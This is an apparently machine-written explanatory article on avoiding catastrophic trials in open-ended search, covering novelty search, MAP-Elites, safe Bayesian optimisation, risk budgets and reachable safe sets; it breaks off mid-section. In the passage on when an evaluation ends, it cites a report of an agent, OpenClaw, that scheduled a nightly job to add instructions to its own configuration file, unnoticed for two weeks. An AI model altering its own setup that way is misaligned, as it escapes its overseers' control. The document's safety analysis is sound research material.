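# Open-ended search without evaluating catastrophic candidates

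## Open-ended search and the problem of harmful trials

Open-ended search is a family of computational methods that keep generating new and varied candidates instead of optimising towards one fixed goal. The candidates can be robot controllers, molecules, computer programs or AI agents. The idea comes from artificial life, a field whose researchers try to reproduce some of the inventiveness of biological evolution in digital worlds. In Tierra, a system from the early 1990s, self-copying programs shared one computer memory, and parasites evolved among them, followed by parasites of the parasites. Machine-learning researchers later took up the idea for practical ends such as designing neural networks. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) contrasts open-ended search with directed search, in which the experimenter specifies a formal objective and an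 optimiser adjusts parameters to meet it.

An open-ended search evaluates a candidate by trying it, which can mean running a program, driving a robot for ten seconds, or making a compound and giving it to an animal. A bad candidate usually wastes only a little time. But some trials do irreversible harm, such as breaking the robot or killing the animal. A candidate is catastrophic if evaluating it causes such harm. The requirement never to evaluate a catastrophic candidate is hard to meet, because a search ordinarily identifies bad candidates by evaluating them.

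### Novelty search

Most search algorithms follow an objective function, a score meant to rise as candidates get closer to the goal, but this score can mislead the search. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) give the example of a Chinese finger trap, where the direct approach of pulling the fingers apart fails and escaping requires first pushing them together. Their remedy, novelty search, ignores the objective and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones.

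Their version works on a population of neural networks, each of which controls a simulated robot. One round goes like this:

1. The algorithm runs each controller and records what the robot did, using a short description that the user has chosen. For a walking robot this could be the spot where it ends up.
2. It compares that description with those of the current population and of an archive of past behaviours that were novel when they first appeared. The novelty score of a candidate $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ in this collection:

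$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

3. If the score is above a set minimum, the candidate enters the archive for good.
4. The highest-scoring controllers reproduce with random changes, and their offspring go back to step 1.

When novelty search evolves controllers for a two-legged robot, the first ones may simply fall over, and the search rewards those that fall in a new way. Once it has used up the easy ways of falling, only a controller that stays upright for a while still earns a reward. Lehman and Stanley found that controllers evolved for novelty walked significantly further than controllers evolved for walking. In a maze task, novelty search also reached the goal in significantly fewer evaluations than a search that rewarded progress directly. On a physical biped, though, the early part of such a run would be a series of falls.

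### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, reintroduce performance while preserving variety. The user of their algorithm, MAP-Elites, chooses a performance measure and a few features of interest. For robot designs, performance might be speed, and the features might be height, weight and energy use. The algorithm divides the range of each feature into steps to form a grid. It aims to fill each cell, or niche, with the best candidate of its type, such as the fastest tall, heavy, efficient robot or the fastest short, light, wasteful one.

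The algorithm starts by generating a batch of random candidates, evaluating each and putting it in the niche that matches its features. It then repeats the following steps. It picks a filled niche at random and makes a mutated copy of the candidate stored there, the parent, sometimes mixing in parts of another stored candidate. It evaluates this child to get its performance score and its features, and the features determine its niche. If the niche is empty, the child goes in. If it is occupied, the algorithm keeps the better performer and discards the other.

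Much of the method's strength comes from children that land in unexpected niches. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020), a survey of MAP-Elites and related methods, describes a six-legged robot that has to learn to walk in every direction. A set of leg movements that turns the robot right is useless for going forward, but it fills the niche for right turns, and its descendants may make the robot walk forward.

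The same feature makes harmful trials hard to avoid. Lehman and Stanley remark that the space of behaviours "cannot be explored purposefully", since nobody knows in advance how to build a candidate that lands in an empty region of it. Mouret and Clune similarly write that if one could step directly from niche to niche, MAP-Elites would be unnecessary, because one could simply go through the niches exhaustively. A user could label a niche "robot falls down the stairs" and forbid it, but the algorithm could assign a child to that niche only after the robot had fallen, so refusing to store the child would not prevent the fall. Some features, however, such as height and weight, can come straight from the design, while others, such as energy use, require watching the candidate perform. Where danger depends only on features of the first sort, a user can easily check a candidate before the trial.

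In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues thought that open-ended search in the real world was too expensive to be practical, and that many of the near-term risks would come from unexpected failures when agents trained in simulation moved to the real world. That has partly changed. *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning* (2023) reports MAP-Elites-type searches on a physical robot. Plain MAP-Elites found few candidates before the robot left its training zone and the run ended early. Versions with a recovery function to keep the robot inside the zone did better. One reason the paper gives for wanting fewer evaluations is to reduce the probability of damaging the robot.

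*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) applies the same loop to software. Its candidates are coding agents, AI programs that write and edit code. The system keeps an archive of agents, selects parents from it, has them modify their own code to produce new agents, and keeps some of the results. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, lists several related systems, including Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

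### The selective discovery problem

Ecoffet and colleagues used the term "selective discovery" for the problem of finding desirable points in a search space "without ever evaluating catastrophic ones". Their example is a search for robot controllers that must never try one that damages the robot. They asked how far a search can avoid the problematic areas and, where it can, what resources it would take to do so with a guaranteed level of confidence. They answered neither question, but sketched two benchmarks that other researchers might start with. They acknowledged that they had few confident recommendations about the safety of open-ended search in general.

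Selective discovery is a narrower problem than the safety of open-ended AI. It concerns the trials run during a search, whereas much of the 2020 paper is about the products of the search, such as whether an evolved agent pursues what its designer intended. A search can wreck four robots in its trials even if the final controller is harmless.

The closest established field is safe exploration in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and adjusting its policy (its rule for choosing actions) in response to rewards. Safe exploration requires every intermediate policy to be safe, not only the final one. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) treats this requirement as the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general.

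Researchers disagree about whether open-endedness raises new safety problems. Ecoffet and colleagues stress that the designer has only indirect influence, setting the incentives of a whole system of innovation without specifying any single product. Rohin Shah, reviewing their paper in Alignment Newsletter #115, expected the necessary safety work to be much like that for ordinary deep reinforcement learning, differing in difficulty but not in kind. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. They define an open-ended system as one that keeps producing things that an observer with today's knowledge finds harder and harder to predict, so a judgement of safety made today may not hold for what the system produces later.

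For harmful trials, the formal requirement is the same for tuning a single drone as for an endless search, which fits Shah's view. The objection from Sheth and colleagues is about how to meet that requirement. Predicting whether an untried candidate is safe depends mostly on how similar it is to candidates already tried, and novelty search rewards candidates for being different.

### The requirement in formal terms

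Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, gathered the scattered formulations of the problem into one. A safe optimisation problem asks for a candidate $x$ that solves

$$\max_x f(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i(x)\le 0\ \ (i=1,\dots,q),\qquad s_j(x)\ge h_j\ \ (j=1,\dots,p).$$

Here $f$ is the objective, and the $g_i$ are ordinary feasibility constraints. Each $s_j$ is a safety score with threshold $h_j$. A candidate $x$ is unsafe if any of its safety scores is below the threshold for that score, and $s_j(x)-h_j$ is its margin on score $j$. In a common special case, the objective is the only safety score. For example, a therapy that performs below some level counts as harmful. The safety scores are typically black boxes, meaning that they have no formula and their values can be found only by evaluating candidates.

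Kim and colleagues add a failure budget, the number of unsafe evaluations that a run may make. Once a run has used it up, the run has failed and cannot continue. The budget can be large where a failure means only that an expensive simulation crashed, or small where a laboratory owns a handful of test kits. For catastrophic candidates it is zero, and the requirement on a run of trials $x_1, x_2, x_3,\dots$ becomes

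$$s_j(x_t)\ge h_j\quad\text{for every score } j \text{ and every trial } t.$$

The condition applies to every trial, whereas ordinary constrained optimisation restricts only the final answer. The condition also does not involve $f$. Kim and colleagues allow the goal to be learning an unknown function or exploring a space instead of finding an optimum, so an open-ended search fits the definition if we drop the objective and keep the condition on the trials.

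A search that must not evaluate catastrophic candidates needs a safe place to start. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022), in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, note that the user often supplies safe seeds, which are candidates known to be safe before the search starts. Standard MAP-Elites instead starts by evaluating random candidates whose safety is unknown, so a user with a failure budget of zero has to replace that step first.

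Safety constraints differ from feasibility constraints. A feasibility constraint describes what makes a candidate usable, such as the range of settings that an instrument accepts. An optimiser may violate it any number of times, and candidates that do so usually receive a poor score, which steers the search back to the permitted region. A mathematical model can often predict these violations. With a safety constraint, the optimiser cannot learn from violations beyond a fixed budget, and they are harder to predict because the constraint is a black box. The two kinds of constraint are also independent, so a motor command within the permitted range can still snap a leg. Kim and colleagues add that a user may reasonably prefer an algorithm that finds worse solutions if it makes fewer unsafe evaluations.

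Their example of a zero budget comes from spinal cord therapy. Experimenters searched for patterns of electrical stimulation that would improve leg muscle activity in rats with spinal injuries. A bad pattern could set back an animal's rehabilitation, so the experimenters could not risk identifying bad patterns by trying them.

### What the user has to decide

The definition leaves several matters open, and a claim that a search is safe means little until the user has settled them.

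One problem is deciding which harms count. Examples in the literature range from a simulation crash to a broken machine to a human death, and each needs its own score and threshold. The user has to define these before the search begins, but Sheth and colleagues point out that failures are difficult to list in advance when a system keeps producing things outside its design specification. If a search for controllers has a safety score only for motor temperature, it will accept a controller that keeps the motors cool but hits a bystander.

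The user also has to say what counts as an evaluation and when it ends. Kim and colleagues use the word for both computer simulations and physical experiments, but a simulated robot that falls off a cliff harms nothing. The distinction is less clear for software agents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the parent agent modifies the code, so producing one candidate already involves running another. With Live-SWE-Agent, the trial and the real use are the same. Effects can also outlast the trial. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an agent, OpenClaw, that scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later, so an evaluation that ended when the task finished would have missed it. Halting a trial just before the damage is not enough either, because the damage may already be unavoidable. A fast car one metre from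 a wall has broken no rule yet, but it can no longer avoid the crash. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* excludes such cases by requiring policies that stay safe over an infinite horizon.

A smaller, related question is how to handle measurement noise. Kim and colleagues (2022) apply the threshold to the noisy measured value, so a candidate can pass on one trial and fail on the next. Other researchers apply it to the underlying score, which makes safety a fixed property of the candidate.

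Harm can be measured on a scale or recorded only as safe or unsafe. Sometimes an unsafe trial destroys the measurement along with the equipment, so the experimenter learns that a candidate exceeded the safety limit but not by how much. The 2021 definition covers this case by replacing every unsafe score with −1 while leaving the safe scores visible. If the safe scores are hidden too, a search with a zero budget gets very little information, because every trial in a successful run returns "safe" with no indication of how close the candidate is to the limit.

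At the other extreme, Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, add up how far unsafe trials fall short of the threshold. Keeping that sum small makes sense when a muscle-control experiment slightly overshoots a limit. But the sum is the same for ten small shortfalls as for one that is ten times larger, so it is the wrong measure if only the large one is fatal.

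The last decision concerns the level of confidence and what it applies to. Wei and colleagues ask that each trial be safe with at least a chosen probability $\alpha$:

$$\Pr\big(g(x_t)\ge 0\big)\ge\alpha\quad\text{for each } t,$$

where $g$ is their safety score. They relax the demand on purpose, because stricter methods become too cautious to get anywhere in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, limit the share of unsafe trials in a run, and require that this share stay below a tolerated rate with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their example is a drug company that tests molecules on patients and wants few of them to have side effects. In exchange for tolerating some violations they get a guarantee that holds whatever the safety function looks like. SafeOpt, the best-known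 method that aims at no unsafe trial at all, needs strong assumptions about that function.

Neither form is strict enough for irreparable harm. A tolerated rate of 1% over 1,000 trials permits ten catastrophes. The user needs a guarantee on run-level confidence, the probability that the whole run contains no catastrophic evaluation. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) gives a guarantee of this form, that with probability at least $1-\delta$ safety holds jointly at every step.

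### From the risk of one trial to the risk of a run

Suppose each trial carries a risk $p$ of catastrophe, independently of the others. All $T$ trials go well with probability $(1-p)^T$, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1-(1-p)^T.$$

A small risk per trial adds up over a long search. If each trial independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.5% over 100 trials and $1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$ over 1,000. Over 10,000 trials, a modest number for an evolutionary search in simulation, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 22,000.

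To plan a run, the user decides how much total risk to accept and then works out how much to allow each trial. The usual tool is the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If trial $t$ is allowed a risk of $p_t$, the risk for the whole run is at most $p_1+p_2+\dots+p_T$. A user who accepts a 1% risk over 10,000 trials can therefore allow each trial a risk of 0.01/10,000, or one in a million.

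The union bound holds even when trials are not independent, which matters because children in an evolutionary search resemble their parents and may share their flaws. If the trials are independent, the bound is only slightly stricter than necessary here, since the exact allowance would be 1.005 in a million. It can be far too strict when failures are strongly linked. For example, if one hidden flaw would make either every trial fail or none, the whole run is no riskier than a single trial. But a user can justify a looser limit only by knowing how the failures are linked, and nobody knows that at the start of a search.

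The same calculation applies across runs. A laboratory that makes 100 independent runs, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe, again faces a 63% chance of at least one. The user therefore has to set the accepted risk for all the searching they intend to do.

An open-ended search may have no last trial, and then no fixed allowance works. With independent trials, any constant risk above zero makes a catastrophe certain sooner or later. The allowances have to shrink, and fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Allowances proportional to $1/t$ shrink too slowly, because $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ grows without limit. Allowances proportional to $1/t^2$ are enough, because $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots=\pi^2/6$. Giving trial $t$ the allowance

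$$p_t=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2t^2}$$

therefore makes the total exactly $\delta$, however long the search goes on. The device is standard in Bayesian optimisation, where a statistical model fitted to past trials chooses the next one. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) uses the general version, in which step $t$ gets $\delta/\pi_t$ and the numbers $1/\pi_t$ add up to 1. *Optimization as Estimation with Gaussian Processes in Bandit Settings* (2015) gives both the equal split, $\pi_t=T$, and the shrinking one, $\pi_t=\pi^2t^2/6$. Both works use it to limit errors of prediction, and it carries over to harm unchanged.

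For a total risk of 1%, the two ways of dividing it compare as follows:

| Trial | Equal split over 10,000 trials | Shrinking split, no last trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 164 |
| 10 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 16,400 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 164 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 16 billion |

The shrinking split gives each trial a larger allowance than the other split does through trial 77, and a smaller one from trial 78 on. It also assigns 61% of the total to the first trial, which is an odd choice if that trial is a safe seed. A user can choose a different split, since any list of positive allowances with the same total gives the same guarantee.

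A statistical model can, on paper, meet an allowance of one in 16 billion with a moderate increase in caution. If the model's prediction errors follow a normal distribution, the bound in *Optimization as Estimation with Gaussian Processes in Bandit Settings* converts an allowance into the number of standard deviations by which the predicted safety score must exceed the threshold. The equal split needs about 5.1, while the shrinking split needs about 6.8 at trial 10,000 and 8.0 at trial one million. These figures assume that the errors stay normal that far into the tail, where there are almost no observations to test the assumption.

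## When catastrophic candidates can be avoided

A search can guarantee that it never evaluates a catastrophic candidate only if it has at least one safe seed and the problem is structured so that safe trials provide information about untried candidates. The search can then work outward from the seed, but it may never reach some of the safe candidates, including the best ones.

### Why a search needs both

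Without a seed, the first trial could be catastrophic. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), which introduced SafeOpt, calls the problem "clearly a hopeless task" without any assumptions, partly because nobody would know where to start. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) makes the same point about a rover exploring unknown terrain. A seed can come from past use or from reasoning alone. For example, we can work out without a trial that a controller that never powers a robot's motors cannot snap its leg.

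Structure matters because without it, safe results for some candidates guarantee nothing about the others. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and any pattern of safe and catastrophic ones is possible. Even if the first 999 turn out to be safe, the last could still be catastrophic. Inferring from the 999 successes that the last is probably safe assumes that the candidates have something in common, which is a kind of structure.

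*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* proves a version of this for agents that move through an environment. Once the agent has the largest safe zone its current knowledge supports, the zone can grow only if data from inside it narrow down what might happen outside. This requires some form of continuity. Kim and colleagues' survey found that most methods judge untried candidates with either a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the safety score can change with distance, or a classifier. The Lipschitz bound is easier to follow by hand.

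### A worked example on a line

Suppose the candidates are points on a line, such as the settings of one dial on a robot. A candidate is safe if its safety score $s$ is at least 0. Suppose also that the score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and that a trial measures it exactly. If a trial at $x$ gives the score $s(x)$, a candidate at distance $d$ from $x$ must score at least $s(x)-d$. Every candidate within a distance $s(x)$ of $x$ is therefore safe, and we say that the trial clears it.

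The seed at 0 scores 2, so it clears everything from −2 to 2. The search moves right and tries the candidate at 2, which scores 1 and clears candidates up to 3. The one at 3 scores 0.3 and clears candidates up to 3.3. If the score keeps falling at the same rate, 0.7 per unit, the run continues like this:

| Trial at | Score | Clears candidates up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (seed) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
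| 3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 3.3 | 0.09 | 3.39 |
| 3.39 | 0.027 | 3.417 |

The score reaches zero at about 3.43. Each step is as long as the margin of the last trial, and the margin shrinks to zero there, so the search keeps approaching 3.43 without crossing it.

A user rarely knows the exact bound. Assuming 2 per unit instead of 1 would still be correct, but more cautious. Each trial on the last stretch would cover 35% of the remaining distance instead of 70%, so the search would approach the same boundary more slowly. Assuming 0.5 would be unsafe, because every candidate up to 4 would appear safe from the seed alone, even though the true score at 4 is −0.4.

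Too much caution limits the search more when candidates come in discrete steps. Two different programs are at least one edit apart. If the user assumes that one edit can change the score by 5, and the seed program has a margin of 2, the rule clears no other program and the search cannot leave its seed.

Suppose the score rises again further along, so that the candidates from 5 to 8 are safe and some of them perform better than anything near the seed. The search cannot reach them. No trial on the near side can have a margin large enough to clear the candidate at 5, because that margin would also clear the catastrophic candidates just past 3.43. The user needs a second seed on the far side. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* similarly notes that an agent would have to start again inside a disconnected safe zone, although *GoSafe* (2021) can cross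 some gaps by stopping trials early. With two or more dials, a search may also find a safe way around an unsafe region, which is impossible on a line.

### The reachable safe set

The same procedure works in any space where we can measure the distance $d(x',x)$ between two candidates. Let $h$ be the safety threshold, $L$ the Lipschitz bound, and $S$ a set of candidates already known to be safe. Trying everything in $S$ enlarges it to

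$$R(S)=S\cup\{x:\ s(x')-L\,d(x',x)\ge h\ \text{ for some } x'\in S\}.$$

Applying $R$ repeatedly to the seeds $S_0$ gives a growing series of sets. Their limit, $\bar R(S_0)$, is the reachable safe set, which contains all candidates that can be shown safe, step by step, by evaluating only safe candidates. In the example, it extends on the right to the boundary near 3.43 and on the left to wherever the score first reaches zero. If trials measure the score only to within an error $\varepsilon$, Sui and colleagues subtract $\varepsilon$ from $s(x')$, which makes the set smaller.

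Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm can establish the safety of a candidate outside this set. In the example, a different score could match the true one up to 3.43 and then fall by 1 per unit forever, which would make the candidates from 5 to 8 catastrophic. The search cannot safely rule this score out, because it respects the Lipschitz bound and fits the result of every safe trial the search could make. Sui and colleagues therefore compare their algorithm with the best candidate in the reachable safe set rather than the best candidate overall.

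This is still the usual benchmark. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) uses the same construction with a different measure of distance. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) drops the Lipschitz constant and counts a candidate as reachable if the search could safely get to it under every well-behaved function that its statistical model allows. A user who needs the overall optimum can require better seeds instead. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) notes that methods like SafeOpt can start from any number of seeds but may never reach the optimum. Its method avoids this by placing stronger requirements on the seeds. For linear constraints, the number of seeds it needs grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

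The reachable safe set depends on both the problem and the structure the user assumes. If the user knew that the score in the example was a straight line, two exact measurements would determine it everywhere, and the search could go to the boundary in one step. Ecoffet and colleagues asked to what extent a search can avoid catastrophic areas. In principle, it can avoid them completely if it has a seed and a correct assumption about structure, but it must then give up every safe candidate that the assumption does not connect to the seed.

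### Why yes/no labels are not enough

The Lipschitz rule uses the margin of each trial, which a yes/no label does not give. A safe label means only that the score is at least 0, and if it is exactly 0, the rule clears no other candidate. In the line example, a search with only labels could not leave the seed. It also could not clear the candidates between two safe ones. With safe labels at 0 and 1, the score might be 0 at both points and −0.5 halfway between them.

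Additional structure can help, but often only for candidates that lie between ones already known to be safe. If the user knows that the safe region is convex, then every candidate on the straight line between two safe candidates is also safe, but candidates beyond them may still be unsafe.

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) compares yes/no safety labels with numeric safety scores, using the example of a line that is safe on one side of an unknown point and unsafe on the other. The observations form two clusters, one safe and one unsafe. With yes/no labels, safety is uncertain everywhere between the clusters. With numeric scores that vary linearly with position, it is uncertain only in a narrow strip around the boundary, even when the scores are noisy and the labels are not.

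Their algorithm, SABRE, nevertheless learns from labels without ever taking an unsafe action, because they make three other assumptions. SABRE starts with a class of possible safety functions that contains the true one. It also starts with one policy that is always safe, such as "don't move" for a cleaning robot. Between episodes, it can ask a labeller, such as the robot's owner, whether an action would be safe in a situation the robot has already seen. The labeller is essential because they can identify rolling down the stairs as unsafe without the robot having to do it.

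A warning level is another solution, and often a less demanding one. Suppose a sensor on the robot in the line example gives a warning whenever the score is below 0.5, while harm begins below 0. A trial without a warning then has a margin of at least 0.5, so everything within that distance is safe. The search can try 0, 0.5, 1 and so on until it gets its first warning at 3, where it has to stop. That takes seven trials, while the search with exact scores reached the same point in three.

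*Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (2021) assumes only that the safety function is smooth and moves in one direction as a setting increases. Under those assumptions, its method cannot achieve the desired bound by sampling safe points alone, so it allows samples to exceed the safety limit by a chosen amount. For catastrophic harm, this is acceptable only if the user gives the method a limit that is stricter than the real one by at least that amount.

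### When every safe learner must fall short

The argument about the endlessly falling score does not depend on Lipschitz bounds. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, extend it to other kinds of structure. They study a learner that chooses a candidate in each of $T$ rounds and suffers a loss that depends on its choice. It does not know the safety function, only that it belongs to some class, such as all linear functions. Their Proposition 4.6 concerns a set $P^*$ that contains the seeds and has three properties:

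1. Every candidate in $P^*$ is safe.
2. For every candidate outside $P^*$, some function in the class agrees with the true safety function everywhere in $P^*$ but makes that candidate unsafe.
3. The best candidate in $P^*$ has a loss at least $c^*$ higher than the best safe candidate overall.

If such a set exists, then any learner that is safe in every round with high probability has regret at least $c^*T$. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss from choosing the best safe candidate in every round.

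The proof starts by giving the learner all of $P^*$ as seeds, which can only help. The learner has to stay inside $P^*$ until it can verify that some other candidate is safe. Trials inside $P^*$ can at best reveal the exact value of the safety function at every point there, so suppose the learner already has those values. By the second property, for any candidate outside $P^*$ there is still a function that fits all the learner's information and makes that candidate unsafe. If that function were the true one, trying the candidate would break the learner's guarantee. So the learner can never leave $P^*$, and by the third property it loses at least $c^*$ in every round.

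In the line example, $P^*$ is the reachable safe set. Suppose the best controller in it walks at 0.5 metres per second and the best one beyond the gap walks at 0.8. Every safe learner then falls at least 0.3 metres per second short of the faster controller in every trial, however long it runs.

Only the last step of the proof uses the loss, so the rest also applies to a search without an objective. Novelty search could find novelty only inside $P^*$, and MAP-Elites could not fill a niche whose members all lie outside it.

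Sridharan and Yoo require a step to be safe under every function in the class, so a single unfavourable function can rule it out, however implausible that function is. A user who accepts a probabilistic guarantee can instead assign probabilities to the functions and allow a step if the total probability of the unfavourable ones is below the risk allowance for that trial. The confidence that the whole run is safe then depends on how accurate those probabilities are.

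Sridharan and Yoo also show that a seed can be safe but useless. In their example, candidates are vectors $a$, and a candidate is safe if $f\cdot a\le 0$ for an unknown vector $f$ of length at most 1. The only seed is $a=0$. The product is 0 for every $f$, so the learner learns nothing about $f$ however many times it tries the seed. A controller that keeps the motors off has the same defect. SABRE can start from "don't move" only because the labeller answers questions about other actions.

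Better seeds remove the difficulty. If the constraint is $f\cdot a\le b$ for some known positive $b$, and the seeds are all the candidates of length at most $b$, the learner can measure $f$ in every direction. For linear losses, Sridharan and Yoo give an algorithm whose regret then grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, so the average loss from playing safe shrinks towards zero. If only the average violation has to vanish, the learner can try doubtful candidates, and even the problem with the single seed at 0 becomes solvable, but a zero failure budget doesn't allow this.

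### Agents that must try everything

Sridharan and Yoo's learner stays safe but gives up the optimum. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines the opposite choice, an agent guaranteed to become optimal. It proves that, under one assumption about the world, such an agent ends up either "destroyed" or "incapacitated" with probability 1.

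The agent acts in a single life without resets and receives rewards between 0 and 1. Its environment can be any whose probabilities a computer can calculate, and it cannot rule any out in advance. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward converges to the best achievable from its current position. This is a fairly low standard, because an agent at the bottom of a pit meets it by doing as well as possible from there.

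The assumption, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven, is that in the real environment the agent's prospects never come close to near-maximal reward forever. The theorem is that, under this assumption, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, there is no recurring and recognisable situation in which a fixed plan would have at least some fixed chance of causing it. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction has become inaccessible to it. They reason that a capable agent in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself, so an agent that has lost all such means must have lost a great deal of ability.

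The proof relies on a lemma that the agent must try everything:

1. Suppose that the agent tries some plan a few times in a situation that keeps recurring, and then never again.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the agent carries out the plan once more, after which all rewards are maximal forever. A computer could calculate this environment too, so the guarantee of optimality covers it.
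3. The agent never carries out the plan again, so it behaves the same in both environments. By the No Heaven assumption, its prospects stay below the maximum.
4. In the second environment it therefore keeps passing up a perfect future, which contradicts the guarantee.

The agent must therefore carry out every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If destruction remains accessible, one of these plans has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent each time it is carried out, so the agent is certain to be destroyed eventually.

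Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time. They add that the three best-known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even where the No Heaven assumption fails. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, which he could never know for sure without jumping.

The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee of asymptotic optimality. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward given its beliefs, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until it switches to 1 at an unknown step, and the agent initially assigns a probability of one half to the switch never happening. At the start, trying the second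 action once has an expected value of 0.59, against 0.5 for never exploring, so the agent tries it. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the switch will never happen, and a further try has an expected value of at most 0.46. It therefore stops exploring, and if the switch happens at step 5,000, it never finds out.

### Novelty without a promise of optimality

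Novelty search and MAP-Elites are not guaranteed to be optimal in every environment, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. They can keep producing new candidates within a reachable safe set for as long as the set contains behaviours they have not yet found. But a search can still end up trying everything for other reasons.

A search guaranteed to find the global optimum over a space with a catastrophic region must eventually sample inside that region. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) proves that a search can find the maximum of every Lipschitz function, whatever the constant, if and only if its trials eventually come arbitrarily close to every point in the space. If the search never enters some small ball, we can add a spike inside the ball that is higher than anything elsewhere, and the search will miss it. *A Unifying Framework for Global Optimization* (2025)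 gives a formula for such a spike, a cone more than twice as high as the function's whole range. The argument is weaker if the Lipschitz constant has a known bound, because a small ball cannot then contain a high spike. A search guaranteed to fill every niche must also sample catastrophic candidates if some niches contain nothing else.

Mutation can also lead a search everywhere, even without an explicit guarantee of doing so. A common kind of mutation adds random noise that can occasionally move a child to any part of a bounded search space. If the chance of landing in the catastrophic region stays above some fixed positive value, and nothing screens the children before their trials, an endless run will evaluate a catastrophic candidate with probability 1.

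The theorem's second outcome, incapacitation, can be useful to someone running a search. Cohen and colleagues remark that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. A laboratory that limits motor power until no controller can break the robot has made that catastrophe inaccessible, so the search can test any controller. However, it will not find controllers that need more power. Cohen and colleagues instead let a trusted mentor explore.

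### A test for a particular problem

A user can check whether a planned search is able to avoid catastrophic candidates by answering these questions in order:

1. **Is there a seed?** The user should be able to name a safe candidate and give a reason for believing that it is safe.
2. **Is the seed informative?** Its trial should be able to turn out differently depending on where the danger lies. A controller that keeps the motors off fails here.
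3. **What rule clears an untried candidate?** With a Lipschitz bound, the user needs a value for the bound, a reason to trust it, and a distance that they can calculate before the trial. With yes/no labels, they need a warning level or some other structure.
4. **Does the rule clear anything new?** Dividing the seed's margin by the bound gives the length of the first step, and at least one other candidate has to lie within it.
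5. **Can the search reach the candidates that matter?** The user should try to describe a safety function that fits every result a safe trial could give and still makes those candidates catastrophic. If there is one, the search needs another seed or a stronger assumption.
6. **Does the plan promise too much?** A global optimum or a full grid of niches may require trials in the catastrophic region.

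Spinal cord stimulation, one of the applications on which Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt, suits this kind of search fairly well. Doctors can start from stimulation patterns they know are safe, similar patterns tend to have similar effects, and the response is measured as a number. Question 5 remains open, so the search is guaranteed to find only the best pattern that it can reach safely from those starting points.

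A coding agent that rewrites its own code can use its current version as the seed, but it fails question 3 if distance is measured only by the number of edits. Changing one line can turn a command that lists files into one that deletes them, so there is no useful bound on how much one edit can change the agent's behavior. The user needs a different source of structure, or has to arrange the trials so that deleting the files does no lasting harm.

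## Expanding outward from candidates known to be safe

The line example had exact scores and a known Lipschitz bound. Real trials give noisy scores, and a user who has never seen the danger can only guess how fast the score falls. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, fits a statistical model to past trials and evaluates a candidate only if the model's pessimistic prediction of its score reaches the threshold.

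### Confidence bounds from a Gaussian process

The model is a Gaussian process, which predicts an unknown function and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Its main component is the kernel $k(x,x')$, the covariance that the user assumes between the scores of two candidates. A typical kernel is large for similar candidates and shrinks towards zero as they become less alike.

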